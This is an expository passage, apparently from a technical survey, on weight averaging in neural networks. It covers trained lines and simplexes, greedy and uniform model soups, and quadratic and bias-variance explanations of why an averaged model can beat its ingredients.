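A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The simplex centre had a lower calibration error than standard training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the midpoint of a ResNet50 line was also better calibrated after 100, 200 and 300 epochs, although it was less accurate after 100.

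To test robustness, Wortsman and colleagues gave a fixed fraction of the training images random labels. A large network eventually memorises these labels, which harms its accuracy on new images. The simplex centre was more robust than SWA on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the midpoint of a line did better than a standard network, even when they stopped training the standard network at its best point, before it began to overfit. This was a demanding comparison because choosing that point requires knowing the accuracy on correctly labelled images.

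Wortsman and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on photographs altered by effects such as snow or reduced contrast. The relative change is the change in accuracy divided by the accuracy on clean images, so a fall from 75% to 45% is a relative change of −40%. At medium severity, the midpoint of a layerwise WideResNet50 line lost less relative accuracy than the standard network on all but two types of alteration. Networks on the same line with similar accuracy on clean images could also differ noticeably on altered ones, so someone with a few labelled examples of the altered images could use them to choose α. Wortsman and colleagues estimated the possible benefit by picking the best of 11 values of α on the test images themselves, which, as they acknowledge, gives an optimistic figure.

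### Can a straight line hold a full-strength ensemble?

Separate runs make good ensembles and have a high barrier between them, which could mean that diversity requires a barrier. Wortsman and colleagues looked for a counterexample in which two linearly connected networks are individually no better than standard ones but form a better ensemble. Without the condition on individual accuracy, the ensemble might be better only because its members are.

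They found such a pair with WideResNet50 on ImageNet. They trained a line for 300 epochs and took the networks at α = −0.05 and α = 1.05, which are slightly beyond its ends and 10% further apart than the endpoints. Neither was more accurate than a standard network trained for 100 epochs, but their ensemble beat an ensemble of two such networks. This shows that two networks can form a strong ensemble without a barrier between them, at least for this architecture and dataset. It is not evidence that training a line is more efficient, because the two standard networks took only 200 epochs in total.

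Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about larger ensembles in *How Good is a Single Basin?* They trained five ResNet-20s from a shared start, so that even random mixtures of all five networks' weights stayed accurate, and compared them with five trained from separate starts. They then repeated both experiments with distillation, in which a network learns to match another network's output probabilities in addition to the correct labels. When the distilled networks shared a start, each one learned from a different separately started network. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

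| Five ResNet-20s | Average member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Separate starts | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Shared start | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| Separate starts, distilled | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| Shared start, distilled | 75.3% | 77.6% |

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains ensembles nearly as good as those from several basins, but they are hard to find without help from other basins. The table supports this more clearly for accuracy than for diversity. With a shared start, distillation raised the average member's accuracy by 1.8 points and the ensemble's by 1.6, so the ensemble improved because its members did, and the gain from combining them did not grow. When both ensembles were distilled, the one with a shared start still trailed the one with separate starts by 0.9 points, down from 2.2 without distillation. The gap was larger for vision transformers on Tiny-ImageNet, where distilled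 networks with a shared start reached 42.3% and undistilled networks with separate starts reached 44.1%.

### Why joint training does not connect separate runs

The low barrier on a trained line comes from the joint training, not from the random starting weights of its endpoints. When Wortsman and colleagues gave both endpoints the same starting weights, the distance and angle between them after a few epochs were almost the same as with different starting weights. Training therefore produces the final separation between the endpoints.

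Training a whole line of networks at once shows that weight space contains long, straight segments of accurate networks whose endpoints behave differently. This training finds the segments using a gradient shared across the line, which separate runs lack. In separate runs, each network is updated using only the loss at its own weights, so a high loss halfway between the two networks affects neither of them.

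Methods that start from two trained networks therefore still use curves. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026), for example, trains two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs each, then fits a Bezier curve between them for another 50 epochs.

### Later uses of trained lines and simplexes

Some later methods give the position on the line a meaning, such as the balance between two tasks. *Pareto Manifold Learning* (2022) trains a simplex for several tasks at once and uses the same numbers to mix the networks and to weight the losses. With two tasks, a draw of (0.3, 0.7) mixes 30% of the first endpoint's weights with 70% of the second's, and the resulting network is trained on 30% of the first task's loss plus 70% of the second's. After training, a user can choose a compromise between the tasks by choosing a point on the line.

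A full set of weights for each task takes a lot of memory. In *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024) instead used one shared network and a small adapter for each task. An adapter is a correction to a weight matrix, stored as the product of two much thinner matrices. On CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, the adapters added 4.2% to the memory needed, while full copies added 23.8 times as much. Dimitriadis and colleagues also replaced the random draws with evenly spaced ones, because random draws can bunch together and leave some compromises poorly trained.

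Grinwald, Wiesner and Nakajima (2024), in *Federated Learning over Connected Modes*, applied simplex training to federated learning, in which several organisations or devices train a model together without sharing their data. Participants with similar data train neighbouring parts of one simplex, and each ends up with a model suited to its own data. The differences between participants' data keep the endpoints apart, so the method needs no penalty to do so. It was more accurate than the existing methods they tested, both on each participant's data and overall. These results provide little evidence about barriers in deep networks, because only the last layer varies across the simplex. With the other layers shared, averaging last-layer weights is the same as averaging output scores. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss on a line cannot rise above the straight line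 between the endpoint losses, however the last layers were trained.

Bayesian inference averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights, but sampling from the full weight space takes a lot of computation. Dold and colleagues therefore trained a curved path through that space and sampled around it. They tested this on five small regression datasets, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. On a dataset of aerofoil noise measurements, the prediction error was 0.18, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.15 for sampling from the full weight space. On MNIST, sampling in more directions around the path improved the predicted probabilities but not necessarily the accuracy.

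The largest test so far is on Qwen2.5 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and trained only adapters. They found barriers in training loss on straight lines between separately trained adapters. But when they trained all the points of a segmented curve together, the training loss stayed low along it.

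These barriers are not quite the same as barriers between fully fine-tuned models. An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix, and the line averages A and B separately. The midpoint of two adapters therefore adds

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

whereas averaging the full weight matrices would add ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The mixed products, such as B₁A₂, combine halves that never trained together. This is the same problem as in the two-weight network, and it can cause a barrier even if the line between the two full models has none.

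Low training loss along the jointly trained curve did not reliably improve test results. With nine anchor points, averaging predictions over the curve gave 90.6% accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 90.2% for an ensemble of nine separately trained adapters. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions it gave 87.6%, below both the ensemble's 89.7% and a single adapter's 89.2%. The curve also required more computation per answer, because the paper's rule for spacing the points means averaging 49 networks instead of nine. Joint training took 12 hours on the reading questions, compared with 19 for training the nine adapters separately and then fitting a curve through them.

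## Model soups: averaging fine-tuned models

People who fine-tune a pretrained model usually do so many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several versions instead. The versions all start from the same pretrained model but can differ in learning rate, data augmentation, length of training and random seed.

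### Uniform, greedy and learned soups

If S is the set of models in the soup and |S| is their number, the soup has weights

θ_soup = (1/|S|) Σ θᵢ, summed over the models i in S.

A uniform soup includes every model, so a few bad ones can ruin it. A greedy soup includes only models that pass a test:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on a held-out validation set and sort the models from best to worst.
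2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model's weights with those of the models already in the soup, counting each equally, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy is at least as high as before, and otherwise reject it. Go back to step 3 until the list runs out.

Suppose models A, B, C and D have validation accuracies of 80.0%, 79.6%, 79.3% and 78.5%. The recipe might go like this:

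| Models averaged | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy to match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | none | start with A |
| A, B | 80.6% | 80.0% | keep B |
| A, B, C | 80.1% | 80.6% | reject C |
| A, B, D | 80.8% | 80.6% | keep D |

The final soup is (θ_A + θ_B + θ_D)/3. The recipe leaves out C, even though C is more accurate than D on its own, because it keeps a model only if that model averages well with those already chosen. It never tries a rejected model again, so the order of the models can affect the result.

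A greedy soup can't score below the best single model on the validation set, because it starts with that model and adds another only if the validation score doesn't drop. It may still score lower than that model on new images. Because the soup is chosen through many comparisons on the same validation images, its score on them will tend to be a little too high. For ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues used about 2% of the training images for validation and measured final accuracy on separate images.

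A learned soup gives the models unequal shares. Gradient descent on the validation set chooses shares αᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1, and an inverse temperature γ, to minimise

Σⱼ ℓ(γ f(xⱼ, Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ), yⱼ)

where ℓ is the loss and j runs over the validation examples. In a variant, each layer has its own set of shares. Both versions need all the models in memory at once, which is difficult for large networks, and Wortsman and colleagues made the greedy soup their main method.

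### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that OpenAI had pretrained to match images with text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation at random. They also tested the models under distribution shift, using images that differ systematically from the training images. The last column gives the average result on five such test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs.

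| Method | ImageNet | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Learned soup, separate shares per layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Learned soup | 80.89% | 51.07% |
| Greedy soup, random order | 80.79% | 51.30% |
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |

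The greedy soup kept only five of the 72 models. It came within 0.2 points of the ensemble on ImageNet and matched it under distribution shift, while taking only as much compute to run as one network. The gains under shift were larger and steadier, with all the soups scoring between 50.7% and 51.5%. The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift, so ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable basis for choosing a model if the images are going to change.

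The computation used to train several models could instead go into training one model for longer. Wortsman and colleagues compared these options on a small scale, using three CLIP models that differed only in the strength of their data augmentation. The best of the three scored 79.08%, and their soup scored 80.24%. A single model trained for three times as many epochs, with the three augmentations mixed at random, scored 78.38%. At a lower learning rate, the soup led the longer run by only half a point, 80.08% to 79.59%. Training one network to imitate the ensemble of three gave 79.79% at the higher learning rate and 79.88% at the lower, but took about as much computation as training the three models.

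The greedy recipe also worked for other pretrained models. With 12 fine-tuned versions of ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, the greedy soup averaged five of them and scored 0.5 percentage points higher than the best single model. All 12 were accurate, and here the uniform soup beat the best model too. The largest experiment used ViT-G, which Google had pretrained on JFT-3B, an internal image collection. The greedy soup combined 14 of 58 fine-tuned models and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The single model with the best validation accuracy scored 90.72%. Under distribution shift, the soup averaged 85.02% and that model averaged 84.38%. Each model in the soup was already a running average of the weights from one training run, so averaging across runs improved accuracy beyond what averaging within a run had achieved.

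### Small gains on text

The gains were smaller and less certain on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of T5 and two of BERT on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language tests. The tasks were recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence implies another, judging grammar, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They trained 32 versions for each of the 20 combinations of model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single version in ten combinations and tied with it in the other ten.

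The middle-sized T5 improved on all four tasks, for example from 78.3% to 79.1% on sentence implication. That test has only 277 examples, so the gain is two more correct answers. The scores also come from the validation sets. If the models to average were selected using the same examples, the scores could not have fallen.

Uniform soups often failed badly. On paraphrases, the larger BERT's soup scored 15.8, compared with 88.8 for its best single version, and on grammar the largest T5's soup scored zero, compared with 61.7. The search covered a thousandfold range of learning rates, and Wortsman and colleagues suggest that its breadth may have caused the failures. Juneja and colleagues found that BERT models fine-tuned with identical settings can also end up in different basins, so the settings may not be the only cause.

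### When soups fail or gain little

A high learning rate can take fine-tuned models out of their shared basin. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of CLIP models and interpolated between them. When both models used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or one used 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the other 3 × 10⁻⁶, some networks on the line were more accurate than either endpoint. When one used 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the other 3 × 10⁻⁴, error rose along the line. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports the same failure at high learning rates and with too much weight decay.

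Models trained at a learning rate high enough to cause a barrier do little damage to a greedy soup. They are usually less accurate, so the recipe tries them late and rejects them. For pairs of CLIP models trained at high rates, averaging the outputs worked better than averaging the weights, but pairs trained at moderate rates did better still with either method.

Settings other than the learning rate also matter. Some of the ViT-G models used sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at slightly perturbed weights to find flatter regions. Models trained with the same perturbation on all processors could go into the soup, but adding models for which each processor applied its own perturbation caused a large drop in validation accuracy.

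Pretraining data affects how much averaging helps. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less varied dataset than CLIP's, gained less from a greedy soup in the same hyperparameter search. Ensembles of these models also gained less than ensembles of CLIP models, so a barrier is unlikely to be the main reason, since it would hurt only the soup. Averaging fails without shared pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that soups of separately pretrained language models scored close to random.

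Soups also lack the calibration benefit of ensembles. With 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed, both the uniform soup and the ensemble were more accurate than single models, but only the ensemble was better calibrated. This is probably because averaging the models' outputs lowers confidence on images where they disagree, while a soup produces only one output, so there is no disagreement to lower its confidence. The midpoints of jointly trained lines did improve calibration, so not every interpolated network has this problem.

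### No worse than the ingredients, or better than the best?

People use soups as evidence for two claims. The weaker claim is that the averaged model's accuracy is at least the mean of its ingredients' accuracies. The stronger claim is that the averaged model is more accurate than its best ingredient. If two models score 80% and 76% and their midpoint scores 79%, there is no barrier, but the 80% model is still the better one to use.

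The uniform CLIP soup falls between the two claims. At 79.97%, it was more accurate than all but the best of its 72 models. The greedy soups for CLIP and ViT-G support the stronger claim on new images, where the recipe does not guarantee it. The ViT-G soup even beat the individual model with the highest test accuracy, 90.78%.

The greedy recipe's guarantee can make averaging look more reliable than it is. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) examines whether greedy selection itself helps or mostly benefits from starting with the best model. A related greedy procedure that started from the weakest model often did significantly worse than combining all the models, because it rejected models that brought no immediate improvement.

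Low barriers are necessary but not sufficient for the stronger claim. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) found no significant barrier between its candidate models, but notes that averaging gains little when the candidates are too similar, as when they differ only in learning rate.

More recent image experiments have mostly found small gains on ordinary test images. In *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026), the base model scored 71.43%, the greedy soup 72.23% and the uniform soup 72.36%. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet at several learning rates. The best single model scored 79.05%, the uniform soup 79.12%, the greedy soup 79.34% and the ensemble 80.09%. On two sets of artificially corrupted images, the uniform soup beat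 both the ensemble and the single model with the best ImageNet accuracy. The uniform soup scored 30.9% and 22.1%, the ensemble 30.0% and 20.1%, and the single model 28.7% and 18.7%.

Fuller and colleagues also tested how different the ingredients can be. They took one pretrained network and trained four copies on ImageNet images without labels, each with a different learning objective. One copy learned to fill in hidden patches of an image, and another learned to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. They then fine-tuned all four with labels and tested 64 mixtures of the weights on eight test sets. On every test set, the best network was a mixture and the worst was one of the four ingredients. Copies of one pretrained network can therefore be mixed successfully even when they spend part of their training on different objectives.

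The gains were larger when the unlabelled training images were corrupted in ways similar to the test images. For one type of corrupted data, the soup scored 35.7%, against 31.4% for the ingredient with the best accuracy on clean images. That ingredient was also trained on corrupted images, so the extra data alone cannot explain the difference. But another ingredient may have done better on corrupted images, so the comparison doesn't show that the soup beat every ingredient.

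### Averaging different seeds of one recipe

In November 2026, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tested soups on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and chooses one of several described options without generating text. They fine-tuned it four times with the same recipe and different random seeds. The four models averaged 92.1% on 743 questions. Their soup beat that average by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.6 to +1.3). It scored 92.5%, just below the best of the four at 92.6%. Khan and colleagues conclude that a soup of seeds "costs nothing and does not help measurably".

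This result fits the weaker claim, but it is not much evidence against the stronger one. With 743 questions, one point is about seven answers, and the greedy soups' gains of 0.2 to 0.7 points for CLIP, ALIGN and ViT-G all lie inside the interval. Models that differ only in seed also vary less than the models averaged in those soups. Averaging did give a measurable gain in one case, with a second recipe that added training examples with altered option names so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. Averaging pairs of models from this recipe raised accuracy by 1.1 points over their mean, with an interval from +0.6 to +1.7. The averaged models had a mean accuracy of 93.7%, above the best single model's 93.0%.

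Khan and colleagues also report a barrier of 0.7 points, or about five questions, between two seeds of the plain recipe, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5 points. This is weak evidence of a real barrier. The dip was at α = 0.1, close to one end of the line, and they found it by taking the lowest of nine points, which tends to give a positive barrier even when accuracy is only fluctuating at random.

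A larger barrier in the same study, of 6.8 points, comes from measuring against the mean of two very unequal endpoints. When the option names were attached to the wrong descriptions, the plain model answered 32.7% of questions correctly and the model trained on altered names answered 82.3%, for a mean of 57.5%. The lowest accuracy on the line between them was below that mean but still well above the plain model's, and the midpoint scored 70.9%.

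Averaging models that had learned different skills preserved much less of their improvement than training on all their data together. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned four specialists, each with one extra kind of training example, and measured how much of each specialist's improvement over the plain model remained in their average. The average kept 52% of the improvements and gained 1.7 points in general accuracy. Two models trained on all the examples together achieved 120% and 116% of the improvements, using about twice the compute of one plain training run. The training and test data were synthetic, with labels from a language model, and all the models came from one base, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings.

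### Methods that need fewer fine-tuned models

Dozens of fine-tuning runs take a lot of compute, and several methods are designed to get similar results from one or two. WiSE-FT, which predates model soups, interpolates between a fine-tuned model and the pretrained one. This often recovers accuracy under distribution shift that was lost during fine-tuning. Model Stock, from 2024, averages two fine-tuned models and then moves each layer back towards its pretrained weights, further where the two models' changes are less aligned.

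Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, adjust a single fine-tuned model with a method they call MonoSoup. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. They split these into a strong part and a weak part, and replace the original change with

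(1 − s) × strong part + s × weak part, where s = r + (1 − r)c

Here r is the squared ratio of the strongest pattern in the weak part to the strongest overall, and c is the size of the weak part relative to the whole change. If r = 0.04 and c = 0.5, then s = 0.52, so the strong part shrinks to 48% of its size and the weak part to 52%. Both multipliers are at most 1, so the method always moves the model towards its pretrained weights, as WiSE-FT does, but it shrinks different patterns by different amounts. Despite its name, the method does not average fine-tuned models, so its success is not evidence about barriers between them.

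The MonoSoup tests used 70 of the CLIP models from the original soup experiments. Starting from the model with the best accuracy under shift, MonoSoup raised that accuracy from 50.7% to 50.9%, or to 51.6% with a manually set split between strong and weak components. The greedy soup had 50.7%, but it scored 81.0% on ImageNet, while the adjusted model scored about 78%. Starting from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, MonoSoup reached 80.3% on ImageNet and 48.9% under shift, below the greedy soup on both. The strongest result therefore still requires training 70 models and testing them on shifted images to choose the starting model. MonoSoup helps poor models more, raising the accuracy of the one that did worst under shift from 36.7% to 42.8%.

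In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) start from two fine-tuned models and their average. They move each of the three towards and away from the pretrained weights in steps of various sizes, keeping any move that improves accuracy on a small validation set. They then average the three results, repeat the search with much smaller steps and keep the best network found. The table shows their results for CLIP, with shift accuracy averaged over three test sets.

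| Method | ImageNet | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 63.3% | 47.2% |
| Better of the two fine-tuned models | 78.4% | 41.9% |
| Average of the two | 79.0% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock | 79.7% | 48.9% |
| Search, validated on ImageNet | 79.5% | 47.5% |
| Search, validated on ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2% | 51.9% |

The plain average beat both fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on each of the shifted test sets, so two ingredients can be enough for the stronger claim. The search did best under shift when it used labelled examples of shifted images, which Model Stock doesn't use, but it then scored 2.5 points lower than Model Stock on ImageNet. With only ImageNet images for validation, the search scored lower than Model Stock on all four test sets.

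Since all these methods move models back towards the pretrained weights, the same effect might explain ordinary soups' accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues tested this by interpolating between CLIP's pretrained weights and each of their fine-tuned models. The uniform and greedy soups had a better combination of accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift than any network on those lines, and moving the soups themselves towards the pretrained weights further improved their accuracy under shift.

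## Why an average can beat the models it is made from

The greedy soups of CLIP and ViT-G models were more accurate than any single model in them. The simplest explanation is that if two models lie on opposite sides of a valley in the loss, the point halfway between them can have a lower loss than either.

### Averaging in a quadratic bowl

Near a minimum θ*, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic:

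L(θ) = L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

Here L* is the loss at the minimum and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. At a minimum, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so vᵀHv is never negative. The bowl picture assumes that this formula holds over a region containing both endpoints.

Let a = θ₁ − θ* and b = θ₂ − θ* be the endpoints' displacements from the minimum, and let Δ = θ₂ − θ₁ = b − a. The midpoint's displacement is (a + b)/2, so its loss exceeds L* by ⅛(a + b)ᵀH(a + b). Multiplying out gives

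(a + b)ᵀH(a + b) = 2aᵀHa + 2bᵀHb − ΔᵀHΔ

and therefore

L(midpoint) = ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] − ⅛ΔᵀHΔ

Suppose there are only two weights, H is the identity matrix, and the minimum is at the origin with zero loss. The endpoints (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a loss of 0.5, and their midpoint has a loss of 0.25. The endpoints (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) also each have a loss of 0.5, but they are closer together, and their midpoint has a loss of 0.45.

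The midpoint's loss is never higher than the mean of the endpoints' losses, but it can be higher than the better endpoint's loss. With endpoints at (2, 0) and (0, 1), the losses are 2 and 0.5, and the midpoint's loss is 0.625. The midpoint beats both endpoints only if their losses differ by less than ¼ΔᵀHΔ. To beat every model in it, a soup therefore needs models with similar losses whose weights differ in directions where the loss curves.

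At other points on the path, the gain is ½α(1 − α)ΔᵀHΔ, which is also never negative, so the loss never rises above the straight line between the endpoint losses. A barrier above that line therefore shows that the bowl picture is false between those endpoints. The separately pretrained language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, whose soups scored close to random, are a clear example. The absence of a barrier does not prove that the bowl picture is true, since the loss could be flat or uneven without rising above the line.

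In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) used the midpoint gain to test whether the error surface is roughly convex in the region training passes through. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, with a loss that rewards consistent predictions when the image or the weights change slightly. For most pairs of checkpoints from late in a run, the midpoint had a lower error than the mean error of the pair. Checkpoints from this kind of training were further apart than those from ordinary training, and averaging them helped more. Averaging their weights lowered error by 1.2 ± 0.2 points, while averaging their outputs lowered it by 0.9 ± 0.2. These ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that averaging the weights was better.

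*On Defining Neural Averaging* describes a soup as the result of gradient descent. The descent starts at the first model, moves half of the way to the second, then a third of the way to the third, and so on, ending at the uniform average. Each step is a gradient step on ½‖θ − θᵢ‖², which is smallest at model i. This function does not depend on the network's own loss, so the procedure gives the same average whether or not that average is accurate. According to the paper, averaging should work when the models come from one roughly quadratic region and fail when they come from several. This does not explain why fine-tuned models would share a region.

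### Which differences between models help

Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, give a version of the identity for any number of models. They split weight space into perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of H, each with its own curvature λ. The average's loss is lower than the models' mean loss by

½ Σ λ × (variance of the models' positions in that direction), summed over all directions.

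For two models a distance d apart in one direction, the variance is d²/4, so the gain is λd²/8, as before. Suppose two models are 1 apart in a direction with curvature 0.01 and 0.1 apart in a direction with curvature 10. The first difference contributes 0.00125 to the gain, and the second, though smaller, contributes 0.0125, ten times as much. The distance between two models is therefore a poor guide to how much averaging them will gain.

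*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the gain through the cross terms δᵢᵀHδⱼ, where δᵢ is model i's displacement from the minimum and H is the Hessian of the loss there. For two equally good models, the midpoint's excess loss is half of theirs plus ¼δ₁ᵀHδ₂. Suppose H is the identity, and the models sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an excess loss of 0.5. Their cross term is zero, so averaging halves the loss to 0.25. If the second model is at (0.8, 0.6) instead, the cross term is 0.8 and the midpoint's loss is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The paper presents this kind of complementarity as a condition for the averaged model to have a lower loss than the models' mean loss. In a quadratic bowl, though, that happens whenever the models differ in a direction with any curvature, and complementarity only affects the size of the gain.

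The size of the gain can be a misleading goal. Choi and Kim split a collection of training datasets into groups whose gradients conflict, fine-tune one copy of a model on each group, and average the copies. In their analysis, this split maximises the gain, but the derivation approximates each copy's change in weights by the mean gradient of its group. With two groups of equal size, that approximation gives the average the same weights however the datasets are split, so a larger gain can only come from worse copies.

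The method still worked in practice. On eight benchmarks, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights had a mean score of 57.0 with Choi and Kim's method and 54.3 after ordinary training on all the data. They found no barrier on any of the ten lines they tested between four copies and their average. But the averaged model had a much higher training loss than the jointly trained one, 1.17 compared with 0.56 after one epoch. The bowl identity compares an average only with the models it is made from, so it cannot explain why the averaged model scored higher than the jointly trained one. Choi and Kim suggest that averaging prevents overfitting by keeping the model closer to its starting weights.

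### Comparing a soup with an ensemble

A convex loss curve can have its lowest point at one end, so convexity alone does not show that a soup beats both endpoints. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compared the soup with an ensemble that averages the endpoints' scores. Such ensembles often have a lower error than either member, so a soup that behaves like the ensemble should too. For two endpoints, they derived the approximation

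L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½α(1 − α) × { −L″_soup + γ² E[Var(f_Y(x, θ₂) − f_Y(x, θ₁))] }

A negative value favours the soup. L″_soup is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α. The inverse temperature γ multiplies the scores of both the soup and the ensemble. Y is a label sampled from the soup's predicted probabilities for input x, and f_Y is the score for that label. The variance is over Y, and E averages over inputs.

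In the bowl, L″_soup equals ΔᵀHΔ, so at the midpoint the first term is −⅛ΔᵀHΔ, the amount by which averaging the weights improves on the mean endpoint loss. The second term is approximately the amount by which averaging the scores improves on the same mean, which it does because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. The formula subtracts one gain from the other. If the scores changed linearly along the path, the soup and the ensemble would be identical and the two terms would cancel.

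Disagreement between the endpoints favours the ensemble mainly on inputs where the soup is uncertain. Suppose there are two labels, γ = 1, and the gap between their scores differs by 2 from one endpoint to the other. If the soup gives each label a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1, which adds 0.125 to the ensemble's advantage at the midpoint. If the soup gives one label a probability of 0.99, the variance is about 0.04, which adds 0.005.

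Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models that differed in learning rate, augmentation or seed, including pairs in which one endpoint was the model before fine-tuning. They measured each pair at steps of 0.1 in α, on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. When they excluded the models trained at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in both loss and error, and usually had the right sign.

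The formula assumes that the scores change almost linearly along the path. This assumption is likely to fail for models trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which end up far from their starting weights, but the greedy soup procedure often leaves these models out. The formula is therefore most accurate for soups that already work.

For each soup and test set, Wortsman and colleagues picked the γ that gave the soup the lowest loss. Calibrating the ensemble instead of the soup gave very similar results. With γ fixed at 1, the formula predicted differences in error much less well, probably because part of the loss then reflected poorly calibrated confidence rather than wrong labels. Since both γ and L″_soup depend on the soup's measured loss, the formula helps explain a soup's performance but can't replace testing it.

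### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

The comparison with ensembles goes back to Izmailov and colleagues. If several models lie within a small distance D of their average, their outputs differ from one another in proportion to D. The averaged model's output differs from the ensemble's, which is the average of their outputs, only in proportion to D². For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, consecutive checkpoints from one run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of the test images, while the averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

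Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used this result to break down the expected squared error of an average of M models:

error = E[bias² + (1/M) var + ((M − 1)/M) cov] + O(D²)

The bias is the gap between the correct output and the mean output over many runs of a randomised training procedure. The variance measures how far a single run's output strays from that mean, and the covariance measures how much the outputs of two runs stray together. These three terms give the error of an ensemble. The fourth term, called locality, allows for the difference between averaging outputs and averaging weights. D is now the largest distance from any model to the average.

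Suppose the squared bias is 0.02, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.04, and ignore locality. The expected error is then 0.12 for one model, 0.09 for an average of two and 0.066 for an average of ten. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.06.

Each term places a different requirement on the endpoints. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, so the training procedure must already give the right answer on average. Adding models reduces the contribution of the variance, but the covariance is low only if the models make different errors. Locality requires the models' weights to be close together, which tends to make their errors more alike. The formula does not show how close the weights must be, because it gives no constant for the O(D²) term. In practice, Ramé and colleagues required only that the models be linearly connected.

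The decomposition may also explain why soups gained more under distribution shift than on ordinary ImageNet images. Ramé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. When the inputs look different but their correct labels follow the same rule, training constrains the outputs less, so the variance, which averaging reduces, rises. They proved this only for very wide networks and under simplifying assumptions about the data. When the rule itself changes, the bias rises, and averaging cannot help. They showed this on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time.

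They tested the method on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections in which the test images come from a source not used in training. When all the runs began with the same trained output layer, an average of 20 models scored 67.6%, an ensemble of the same 20 scored 67.2%, and the best single model, chosen on validation data, scored 65.6%. With a randomly initialised output layer, the ensemble scored 67.1% and the average 66.8%. The similar scores of the two methods support the decomposition. However, the decomposition does not explain why the average sometimes does better, because it treats the average as an approximation to the ensemble.

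### The flat-minimum explanation

Many papers attribute the success of averaging to flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region. This seems to conflict with the bowl identity, in which a flat loss brings no gain, but averaging can still reduce test error when the training loss and test error are flat over different regions. Suppose the training loss is low and flat from 0 to 10, and the test error is low and flat from 1 to 11. A network at 0.5 then has the same training loss as a network at 5 but a higher test error, because it lies outside the second region.

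Izmailov and colleagues found evidence of such a shift. They drew a line in weight space between a ResNet-164 trained normally on CIFAR-100 and one produced by stochastic weight averaging (SWA). The normal network had a slightly lower training loss but sat near a steep rise at the edge of a flat region. The SWA network was nearer the middle of that region, and its test error was 1.5 points lower. Along ten random directions, they also had to move further from the SWA network than from the normal one to raise the error by a given amount.

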